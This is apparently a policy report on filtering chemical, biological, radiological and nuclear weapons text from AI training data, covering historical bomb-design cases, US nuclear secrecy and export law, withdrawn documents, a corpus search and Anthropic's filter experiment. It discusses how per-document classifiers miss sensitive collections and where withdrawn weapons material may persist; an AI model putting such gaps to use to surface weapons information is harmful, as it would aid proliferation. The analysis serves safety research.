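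The experiment doesn't show that anyone could design a weapon. Someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists would have succeeded, and Frank thought not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, so the conclusion that it would have worked rests on experts' comparisons with weapons they knew. Frank also doubted that stolen blueprints would be enough, since he and most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than documents.

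Secrecy kept the classified literature from the physicists, but they could still read every public document that came close to it. A filter could remove some of those documents too. The team's report has a section on possible security leaks, both in the laboratory and in print, so even their unclassified reading may have included classified information. How much any leaks helped is unknown because the Department of Energy has redacted the details. The department has also withheld the full list of publications the team read, evidently because it considers the selection sensitive even though each item is public. A classifier that scores one document at a time can't detect that kind of sensitivity, so it could pass every publication as harmless and leave the full set in the corpus.

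John Aristotle Phillips is a more famous but weaker example. In 1976, as an undergraduate at Princeton, he wrote a paper on designing an atomic bomb from public information, to show that the government should guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him and refused to give him any secret information. Phillips used published documents and his own calculations, and telephoned companies under false pretences to get answers he couldn't find in print. He received an A. Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, that people on campus argued for months about whether the design would have worked.

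Dyson later wrote that the sketch was too rough for that question to mean anything. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had gathered the information. Zhang and Henderson quote Phillips's conclusion that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". Phillips's paper doesn't support this, since nobody established that the bomb he designed would explode. They also write that the government classified the paper, but the government never seized it, and Dyson took it out of circulation.

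The case is better evidence about research than about design. Phillips found scattered facts, judged which ones mattered and got strangers to fill the gaps. An AI system with a search tool can now do much of the searching and sorting, regardless of what its developer removed from its training data.

Together, the cases make it seem unlikely that a filter could keep a model strong in physics and also make it useless to a skilled designer. They provide less evidence about an unskilled user, who would have to rely on the model's reconstruction without being able to judge it.

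### Material and time

Someone with a paper design still needs fissile material to build a weapon. The National Security Archive calls access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Livermore report estimated that producing it would be the major expense. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, argued after the war for a system that focused more on controlling materials than documents, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. If he was right, filtering nuclear text changes little, because someone who lacks the material can't use the text to build a weapon, and a state that can make the material can hire physicists.

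Most specialists seem to hold some version of this view. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year gathering expert judgements on AI and weapons of mass destruction through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They call the change so far an evolution, and head the nuclear part "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They relied on expert opinion because there are few historical cases, so the study is a careful record of what specialists believe but can't confirm that they are right. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) goes further and argues that the institutions and technology around civil nuclear power make weaponisation extremely difficult. It is a memo advocating nuclear exports, so it deserves less weight.

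Allison and Herzog point out that language models might guide decisions about the fuel cycle as well as about warheads. They are more concerned about detection. Governments have relied on spotting the production of fissile material because it needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Anything that makes production faster or less conspicuous therefore makes a weapons program harder to detect.

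Allison and Herzog express this as an index, RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme at time *t* and *D* is the world's ability to detect one. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection ahead. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve, as commercial technology tends to, while *D* rises in steps, because governments usually improve monitoring after a crisis. If *P* overtakes *D*, a programme becomes more likely to stay hidden than to be detected. The numbers are invented, and Allison and Herzog use the model to organise their argument, without claiming to predict anything. A filter would slow only the part of *P*'s growth that comes from what language models know. Better simulation software and 3D printing would continue to raise *P*.

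Saving time matters only on the slowest part of the work. Suppose a state needs eight years to produce its material and three to design a weapon, and does both at once. A model that cuts the design work to one year does not bring the weapon any closer, but one that cuts two years off production brings it two years closer and gives inspectors two years less to find the plant. A group that steals material does the design work last, and every month it takes gives the police more time to find the group. Decades after the experiment, Selden said that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

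A model's errors matter for a similar reason. A model with gaps in its knowledge will sometimes fill them with plausible mistakes. A good physicist would catch many of these and lose some time, while a weaker one might rely on them. A filter can therefore slow down people who could never have passed Livermore's selection, even if it hardly affects those who could.

The number of capable people may matter most. Frank's three physicists were unusual, and if a model lets less able people do the same work, more governments and groups can try. Allison and Herzog take this seriously because they expect AI to replace some of the skilled staff that a weapons programme has always needed. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states with weak institutions will be able to absorb AI, just as they struggled with earlier nuclear equipment. They answer that general-purpose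 AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it. That is probably true of using a chatbot, but it is less clear that it applies to running an enrichment plant, where much of the skill comes from practice.

If the aim is to delay a state programme, the text most worth removing is about producing fissile material rather than the weapon itself. That text is also the hardest to separate from the civil nuclear industry's literature.

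## How secrecy and export-control law bears on a filter

American law divides nuclear knowledge into open and secret parts, but the public knows only the outline of that division, and a filter that followed it closely could itself reveal secrets. Export rules and a law on weapons instructions also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but they mostly do not restrict published text, which makes up nearly all of a training corpus.

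### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government releases it. Read literally, the definition covers a school textbook's account of a nuclear power station, so in practice its scope depends heavily on what officials have since released.

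Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is protected without an official having to decide that it should be, as one must for other government secrets. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a detailed account from about 2002, explains that the Act doesn't forbid private people to work out such information, but restricts whom they can tell and could in theory take away their right to keep their own notes.

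The government has rarely used this power against private parties. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on uranium enrichment at the commission's request. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy decided that some privately generated information about enriching uranium with lasers was Restricted Data.

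The 2001 decision followed a procedure the Department of Energy adopted in 1998. The current version is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly without giving details. This fits awkwardly with the born-secret doctrine because, on a strict reading, the Secretary merely recognises a status the information already had. But a company has no reliable way to learn that status in advance, and under the same regulations, new information that meets the definition is presumed secret until an official rules on it.

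The regulations also list subjects that officials presume to be open or secret, but a fact about a presumed-open subject can still be secret, and vice versa.

| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and materials | Basic science; properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons |
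| Fissile material | General descriptions of production processes; most reprocessing technology | Details of critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology | Features found only in military reactors |
| Weapons | General effects; the date, place and approximate yield of American tests | Detailed designs, including those of retired weapons; vulnerabilities |

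These lists support keeping nearly all of physics in the corpus, but they are a weaker guide to what to remove. For example, the government presumes that most reprocessing technology is open, though a developer worried about weapons might well want to remove detailed text about it.

The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule in May under which these regulations, including the lists, would expire after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless the department received significant objections. Expiry wouldn't change the Act, so Restricted Data would still be born secret, but developers would lose the published outline and the requirement for a written decision by the Secretary.

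### When sharing it is a crime

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who shares Restricted Data faces up to life in prison if they intend to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and up to ten years if they only have "reason to believe" it will be used in either way. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person has that intent, so a company that unknowingly collects some while copying the web doesn't commit that offence. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

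A stricter rule, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' staff. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data, even if they expect no harm. Because the wording includes contractors of any federal agency, the rule could arguably apply to an AI company that sells its models to the government, even under a contract unrelated to nuclear weapons, though a court might read it more narrowly.

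### The hydrogen bomb article

The main test of the born-secret doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for it, and maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources. He and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of the debate. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

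*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the federal judge's opinion, records the arguments on both sides. The government accepted that some of the information was public but claimed that the article contained a core that nobody had published. It also argued that public facts could become secret when a writer combined them, because the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Bethe, whose own article the government had censored in 1950, stated in evidence for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's article.

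Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication of the objectionable parts of the article while the case continued. He didn't think a reader could build a bomb from the article, since that would take a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he worried that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He also weighed the harm of wrongly silencing a magazine, which a later court could correct, against the risk of a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

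Lawyers and commentators often cite *United States v. Progressive* for the idea that collecting public facts can create a secret, but Judge Warren's finding was more limited than the government's argument. He found concepts in Howard Morland's article that he couldn't find in the public literature. He added that, even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and make the right guesses. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The opinion therefore gives the idea some support, but it doesn't settle whether a collection of public facts alone can be secret.

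The information did not stay secret for long. In a recording by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor described a newspaper reporter who had written a similar article after a week in public libraries, without any contact with the magazine. The magazine's lawyers submitted the reporter's article as evidence. The court's order prevented the editor from telling his audience whether the article was accurate.

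Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopaedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University's free speech centre. Another newspaper printed a letter from a member of the public, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, the appeals court cancelled the injunction without deciding the underlying question, and the magazine published Morland's article in November 1979.

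MTSU's entry describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, which seems too strong. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's preliminary order, and an appeals court has cancelled this one. As of about 2002, the case was the only one the government had brought to control Restricted Data held by an unwilling private party.

### Rules for information that isn't secret

The government also controls some nuclear information that is not classified. Between 1955 and 1978 it released a great deal of nuclear information to encourage civil nuclear power, and officials later concluded that some of it had helped other countries move towards nuclear weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test added to the concern. In response, Congress created a category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information in 1981, which covers security measures, the design of some defence plants, and weapons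 information that was once secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, has a similar category for how its licensees protect nuclear material.

The first of these categories hardly restricts a developer, because the department's rules apply it only to government information and exclude documents already widely available, such as those in public libraries. Its history is still relevant to a filter, because the government has regretted some releases and has withdrawn some documents from public view. A document may therefore be unsafe to train on even if the government released it.

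Export law covers a much wider range of subjects than secrecy law. The Department of Energy's Part 810 rules require authorisation for many kinds of help to foreign nuclear programmes, including sharing unclassified technology. The Commerce Department's export regulations cover dual-use technology, including some related to chemical weapons precursors and production equipment. The State Department's arms regulations cover military technical data. A company can break these rules without sending anything abroad, because showing controlled information to a foreign employee can count as an export.

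All three sets of rules make exceptions for public information. Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. The Commerce Department's rules don't apply to published technology, including technology posted on an open website. The State Department excludes information in the public domain, but defines this by a list of routes such as libraries, patents and open conferences. It has argued that posting military data online without approval can be an illegal export. A developer can generally collect and sort published chemistry without a licence.

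The exceptions don't cover hazardous text that a developer creates to train a classifier. If a chemical company's experts wrote such examples with accurate technical detail, the text would be unpublished and might be export-controlled. If it were, the developer would have to keep it from many of its own staff, and could hardly publish it to lift the restriction. WMDP had to consider these rules even for questions chosen to be safe.

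A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, if the person intends someone to use it in a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to. The law covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applies even to public information. A company that trains a general-purpose model normally has neither the intent nor the knowledge, so the law gives it little reason to filter.

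### Building a nuclear filter from outside

A developer without access to classified information can't know exactly what to remove, because the public lists give only broad subjects. The details are in classification guides, the official instructions on which facts are secret. Many of these guides are classified, and agencies must restrict even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work.

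Secrecy rules would prevent a retired weapons designer from freely labelling documents for a filter. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that something in the open literature is secret or technically accurate, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication. An expert who marked one web page as dangerous and another as harmless would come close to doing both. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons stockpile, can partly avoid this problem by giving developers a list of warning signs that it has cleared for sharing.

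Even if the developer obtained an accurate set of labelled documents, all of them public, the set itself might be secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. They can also classify a large collection of unclassified items if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. The Argonne letter is a close parallel, since the physicists were pointing to sources that anyone could read. The department's decision to withhold the Nth Country team's reading list is also a close parallel.

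The most useful labels are therefore the most likely to be secret. Labels by weapons experts would produce a better classifier, but they would also help a weapon designer find the right documents. The government is unlikely to object to labels by people with no weapons expertise, but many of those labels will be wrong, and the people who know which ones cannot say so.

The text that the filter removes creates a similar problem, and the more accurate the filter, the more sensitive the removed collection is. In the hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, target text was roughly 190 times more common among the removed documents than in the corpus as a whole. A much more accurate filter, with the same recall but only as many wrong removals as right ones, would make it 50,000 times more common, in a collection of about 19,000 documents.

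Deleting the collection immediately would be safest, but the developer could not then check what the filter had removed by mistake. Keeping only the documents' addresses wouldn't help much, because the list would still show people where to find the material. The best compromise is probably to keep a small random sample under tight security and delete the rest, though even a sample could be sensitive if the filter is very accurate.

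A developer doesn't necessarily break the law by running a nuclear filter. The government would normally need a written decision by the Secretary of Energy before treating a private collection as Restricted Data, and sharing the collection would be a crime only if the developer had the intent or reason to believe that the law requires. The risk is greatest if the developer publishes its work. The regulations require anyone who intends to release material that might contain Restricted Data to submit it to the Department of Energy for review first. Researchers who wanted to share a nuclear classifier or test set so that others could check their results could wait a long time for an answer, or receive a refusal that they couldn't explain to readers.

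Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of the born-secret rule. The government can classify research in these fields that it pays for or controls, but a private laboratory's discovery doesn't become secret because of its subject. Researchers can therefore define target text, argue about the definition in public and correct each other's labels, subject mainly to export rules. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that the problem could spread, because recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day produce methods of destruction that nobody should publish.

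### Could a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the "born secret" doctrine might apply to models themselves. If a model's weights are public and someone can extract nuclear weapons information from them, the model might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded that information. They suggest that the classification might cover the whole model or only the weights that hold the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

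The regulations give some support to treating a model's weights as classified. They define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. Separating out the weights that hold the classified information would be difficult, because a model normally stores information across many of them. It might be easier in a model trained with the method from *Beyond Data Filtering*, which directs learning about a chosen subject into a reserved part of the weights.

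The *Progressive* case is central to their argument because a model also assembles its answers from public sources. The comparison is reasonable, but the case gives it limited support. Warren's order was preliminary, the appeals court cancelled it, and he relied partly on his finding that some of the concepts weren't public. The argument is stronger for a model that can work out something unpublished than for one that repeats published material. When officials decide whether to classify new information, they must also consider whether knowledgeable people already know it so widely that classifying it would make the system look foolish. If there is significant doubt, they must leave it unclassified.

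The intent requirement is a further obstacle to prosecution. A developer who releases a general-purpose model doesn't normally intend to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data *will* be used for harm, and knowing that it might be is arguably not enough. Zhang and Henderson answer that Warren inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the danger of the information, although Knoll was convinced that publication would benefit the country. They add that AI companies have made the inference easier by warning publicly about CBRN risks, quoting a 2024 statement by Anthropic that such risks were getting closer.

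General warnings about future models seem weak evidence of what a company believed about a particular model and particular data. The company's own tests would be much stronger evidence. A developer that found its model gave apparently accurate weapons information and released the weights anyway would be in a worse position than the magazine was. A developer that never tested could more easily claim ignorance, so the law may discourage the testing that would reveal a problem. Filtering makes the weights less likely to contain secrets and is evidence of good faith, but the developer's records would also show that it knew about the danger.

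Under export law, publishing a model's weights can take the model outside control, whereas under Zhang and Henderson's argument publication makes the weights themselves a problem. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025, for example, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models but excluded models whose weights were public. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

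The government would have to act before a model's release to achieve anything. It dropped the *Progressive* case once newspapers had printed the information, and copies of an open-weight model spread much faster than copies of a magazine. Zhang and Henderson want federal officials to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to create a testing process that smaller developers can also use. They suggest that large companies may currently be able to settle such questions privately with the government.

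Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may prevent states from regulating nuclear information in AI models, because federal law may already cover the whole field. If so, a state law requiring developers to filter CBRN text might be valid for chemistry and biology but not for nuclear weapons. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest that governments may need to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

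## What the open web and training corpora contain

A pretraining filter can only remove weapons text that is in the corpus, and few people have measured how much there is. Some of it may once have been secret, because governments have released weapons information on purpose and by accident, and have tried several times to withdraw it.

### Released on purpose and by mistake

Physicists were the first to keep nuclear research secret. From 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, pressed his colleagues to hold back papers on splitting uranium, and from mid-1940 a committee of scientists reviewed such papers before publication. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that this worked in at least one case. American scientists withheld a measurement that was useful for designing reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose a design that needed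 a material they could never get enough of. However, a Soviet specialist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

After the war the government released information in stages, and the Department of Energy now runs a public online database of records it has declassified. Officials reviewed those records before releasing them, so most are probably harmless.

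Other agencies' files carried a greater risk of accidental release. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to open most historical records automatically after 25 years. Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear secrets, is exempt, but it also appears in diplomatic and military files, whose reviewers may not recognise it. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998) required the Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Archives to draw up a plan to prevent its accidental release. A 1999 amendment extended the plan to files that were already open.

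According to the text in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, the plan had to include criteria for identifying documents "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets and specify how much agencies would rely on automated tools. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage biology filter uses similar logic.

The Department of Energy (2000) reported to Congress on an audit of about 52 million pages. A further Department of Energy report covered roughly 100 million more, in which reviewers found 840 pages of classified nuclear information in 288 documents. That is about one page in 119,000, close to the rate of one in 100,000 in the hypothetical corpus used earlier. In August 2006 the department reported another 736 such pages among about 465,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy. This rate was higher, about one in 630, probably because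 reviewers had narrowed their search to the files most likely to contain such information.

These figures are unusually good evidence of how rare secret nuclear text is in a large collection, because the reviewers had clearances and classification guides that a company's labellers lack. They are weak evidence about the web, because the files were mostly paper records in an archive and few people are likely to have scanned them before the reviewers withdrew them.

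Many of the secrets would also have been of little use to a weapon maker. The totals include Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and covers military matters such as the number and location of weapons. However, the Department of Energy's *Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* does mention design information, including some from a test that gave insight into weapon technology of around 1960.

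Congress addressed the problem again in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the Department of Energy to check its own national security documents for Restricted Data before releasing them. It also bars the department from using automatic declassification if the Secretary determines that doing so could release Restricted Data.

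### Withdrawals after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, U.S. agencies began to withdraw documents that weren't secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took down its entire website at the request of the Department of Defense and then restored it in parts, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal officials reign in public information after 9/11*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Agencies Pull Sensitive Data Off Web* (2001) that the Environmental Protection Agency removed information on risks at 15,000 chemical plants and other industrial sites. That information was meant for the people who lived near them.

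Other withdrawn material was more closely related to weapons. The Associated Press (2002) reported that unclassified technical reports had disappeared from Los Alamos National Laboratory's website. Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare* reported that the government had also begun withdrawing more than 6,000 documents, mainly about making chemical and biological weapons. Neowin is a technology site and was summarizing a *New York Times* story, so its figure is less reliable than the others.

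Officials were in effect filtering by hand, without having agreed on what to filter. No statute defined the label they used, "sensitive but unclassified", and agencies applied it inconsistently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*. The filtering burdened legitimate users too. One researcher told the Associated Press that his team hadn't expected to spend time cajoling officials for public information.

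In *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11*, Aftergood and Kelly (2002) proposed that officials ask whether terrorists could use a piece of information and whether it had beneficial uses. They noted that a document isn't sensitive merely because its title contains the word "anthrax". Both points apply to a filter. They also saw no valid reason to withhold information that was public elsewhere or easy to deduce. A filter can't use that test, because nearly everything in a corpus is public.

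Aftergood and Kelly called attempts to control documents that agencies had already released "probably futile". *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, a later article in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, describes the 2002 removal of many thousands of declassified documents as "probably prudent" but objects to the wider controls that followed.

### The captured Iraqi files

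On 16 March 2006 the United States government began posting files captured in Iraq to a website. Republican members of Congress had pressed for the release because they believed questions about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes remained open. The site was meant to hold millions of pages, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Access to Saddam-era documents cut* (2006).

Within weeks, United Nations weapons inspectors complained about a file on Iraq's chemical weapons programme. They recognised it because Iraq had given them the same document after the 1991 Gulf War. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that the American authorities removed the file about a week after the complaint. The rest of the site stayed online until 2 November, when the Director of National Intelligence's office suspended access after the *New York Times* asked about nuclear content. Inspectors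 at the International Atomic Energy Agency had also been worried, but the agency hadn't yet warned Washington.

Specialists disagreed about the harm, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right. Voice of America reported that arms control officials believed the nuclear files went beyond what was publicly available elsewhere. Secrecy News was sceptical because people had made similar claims about published documents for decades and the basics of weapon construction had long been public.

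The episode is clearer evidence about reviewing documents in bulk. Officials had cleared the files for release, but outside inspectors found a chemical weapons file among them, which officials then agreed to remove. The inspectors already knew the document, an advantage that a filter's developer rarely has.

### The nerve-agent patent

Patents are harder to withdraw than government files because they are meant to be published. In January 1975 the *Sunday Times* reported that a patent for a nerve agent was freely available at the British Patent Office. A week later it reported that the defence ministry had removed the information, according to *Cabled Briefs* (1975), a foreign news column in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

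A minister's answer in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, explains how the patent became public. In 1962 the government secretly applied to patent improvements in the process for making a family of chemicals that included the agent. The minister said it had never patented the agent itself. By 1973 much of the information was widely known, partly because governments had disclosed it while working towards a ban on chemical weapons. Officials saw no reason to keep the application secret and published it in 1974.

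Withdrawing the information was slow. A ministerial group met twice between February and April 1975, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry for *Ministerial Group on Nerve Gas Patents* (1975). In 1978 a magazine article again raised the availability of nerve gas patents. In a reply recorded in Hansard, a trade minister said that the most recent British patents hadn't been freely available since 1975. The British Library had also had to withdraw equivalent foreign patents and alert other libraries that held them.

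In 1979 an MP was still asking for tighter limits on access. According to Hansard, the minister responsible replied that further restrictions raised a problem of censorship and might put science and industry at a disadvantage. By then the Patent Office was checking every new application for information that could endanger the public and could legally block publication, which is far easier than finding every copy of a document after its release.

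### What a web crawl keeps

Copies are even harder to trace online. The Federation of American Scientists once took down an unclassified report on anti-missile technology after a warning letter from the Department of Homeland Security. The New York Sun's *Watchdog Group Removes Anti-Missile Report From Site* noted that the removal might be moot because another computer still held an automatically cached copy.

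Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying large parts of the web since 2008 and keeps each snapshot. Corpus builders use old snapshots as well as new ones, so a page that its owner deletes today can still be used to train a model next year.

The withdrawals of 1975, 2001–02 and 2006 all happened before the first Common Crawl snapshot. Common Crawl can therefore contain those documents only if someone reposted them, which is perhaps most likely for the ones that made the news. Old technical reports usually circulate as scanned PDFs, but many corpora take text only from ordinary web pages. Developers have started to add text from PDFs, so a corpus built now may contain more of this material than one built five years ago.

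A developer can delete documents from its own copy of a crawl. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, removed text from every website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. Removing withdrawn weapons documents in the same way would require a list of them, and the list itself would be dangerous.

### A search of the Apertus corpus

The developers of the Apertus language models publish their training data, so outsiders can search it for weapons text. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the models. More than half of the indexed text was English web pages that a classifier had rated as reasonably educational. Most of the rest was web text in other languages, with some code, mathematics and old books.

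The index works like a search engine. Software strips web formatting, splits the text into lower-case words and removes accents. A search then finds documents containing the words of a term in the right order. For chemical weapons, the researchers searched for 17 terms from a book of weapons instructions because they suspected that excerpts from it had reached training corpora.

| Language | Documents with a match |
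|---|---|
| English | 2,960,000 |
| German | 580,000 |
| Italian | 230,000 |
| Spanish | 220,000 |
| Portuguese | 220,000 |
| French | 120,000 |
| Dutch | 120,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40,000 |

The total is about 4.5 million, but it may count some documents more than once because the researchers describe the figures both as documents and as hits. The speed and duration of the indexing imply roughly 5.3 billion English documents, so about one in 1,800 had a match.

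Very few of these documents are likely to be dangerous. The highest counts were for common chemicals, including an ingredient of soap and an acid used to make fertiliser, and the researchers expect most mentions to have nothing to do with making weapons. The list also includes explosives and ingredients of fireworks. Removing every match would delete less than 0.1% of the English documents, but a disproportionate share of those about chemistry.

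Rare terms are better evidence, though not conclusive. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues consider two of them unmistakably connected to making chemical weapons, and found many instances of both in non-English text. But one of the two can also form when drinking water is disinfected, so chemists who test water write about it too. Their conclusion that a filter must cover many languages is still sound, because a classifier trained only on English could miss hazardous text in other languages.

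The counts aren't an upper limit on hazardous text either. The search covered just over half of the training data and would miss any document that used other names for the chemicals. About 68% of the documents in the European-language part were duplicates, and the index appears to include only one copy of each. Training also used some pages up to eight times, so the counts understate how often the model was trained on matching documents.

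Searching for distinctive sentences from the book would test whether the corpus contains excerpts, which a search for chemical names can't do. Reading a random sample of the matches would also give an estimate of how many were target text. Both steps are feasible, since building and searching the index took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. The researchers describe the index as effectively an offline search engine for the open web, so it needs protecting from people looking for weapons instructions.

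The weapons search covered only chemicals, and it is unclear whether anyone has done a comparable audit for nuclear or radiological text. The same index could produce those counts with little effort, but secrecy rules would make nuclear matches much harder to interpret than chemical ones.

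## Experiments that trained models on filtered data

To find out what a model loses when a filter removes suspicious text, researchers have to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, and compare them. Counting matches in a corpus only roughly estimates how much suspicious text it holds. Few teams have trained models for this comparison, and most of them removed biology or medical text. Anthropic's experiment of August 2025 appears to be the only published one whose filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons text.

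### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers, which were variations on five ideas.

| Approach | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, rates the text | Low enough for a whole corpus |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, judges the text against a written definition of harm | Too high for a whole corpus |
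| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model steeped in CBRN material and an ordinary one both predict the text; if the first does much better, the text is probably harmful | High, since both versions use Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | A very simple model adds up learned scores for words and word pairs | Orders of magnitude below the small language model |
| Name matching | Software measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

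The researchers generated the harmful test documents by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training answer questions from WMDP. For the harmless ones, they had the ordinary version answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects.

Each classifier then received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

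F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall both are. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Chen and colleagues left name matching out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

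These scores are a poor guide to how a classifier will do on a real corpus. If half the test documents were harmful and the small model's precision and recall were equal, it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would remove about 60 million harmless documents from the hypothetical billion-document corpus to catch 9,400 harmful ones. The real rate was presumably far lower, because ordinary web pages are much easier to tell from weapons text than answers about chemistry and biology are, and because the researchers could raise the threshold. They also read some of the real documents that the classifier flagged and found the kind of material they meant to remove. That is some evidence about precision, but it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

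The small model filtered the corpus. The researchers replaced the removed documents, so both models in each pair trained on the same number of documents. This makes the comparison fair, but it gives the filtered model a little extra harmless text, which could hide some collateral loss from filtering. A developer that has already used all the good text it can find could not replace the removed documents.

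The main test used four-option multiple-choice questions from WMDP, on which guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each ±0.4 points. Filtering therefore reduced the score above guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by one third. At the extremes of both error margins, the reduction could be anywhere from a quarter to two fifths.

The unfiltered model could answer few of the questions without guessing. If it guessed on the rest, its score of 33.7% means it could answer about one question in nine, and the filtered model's 30.8% means about one in thirteen. Released models can answer far more. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a new model, lists four models that score between 64.6% and 76.5% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Anthropic's result doesn't show whether a filter would remove a third of the knowledge in models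 like those.

Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the main result for one at which scores did not fall significantly on any of their tests of harmless capabilities. Those tests covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They apparently chose the threshold after seeing scores on the same tests, so the result may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

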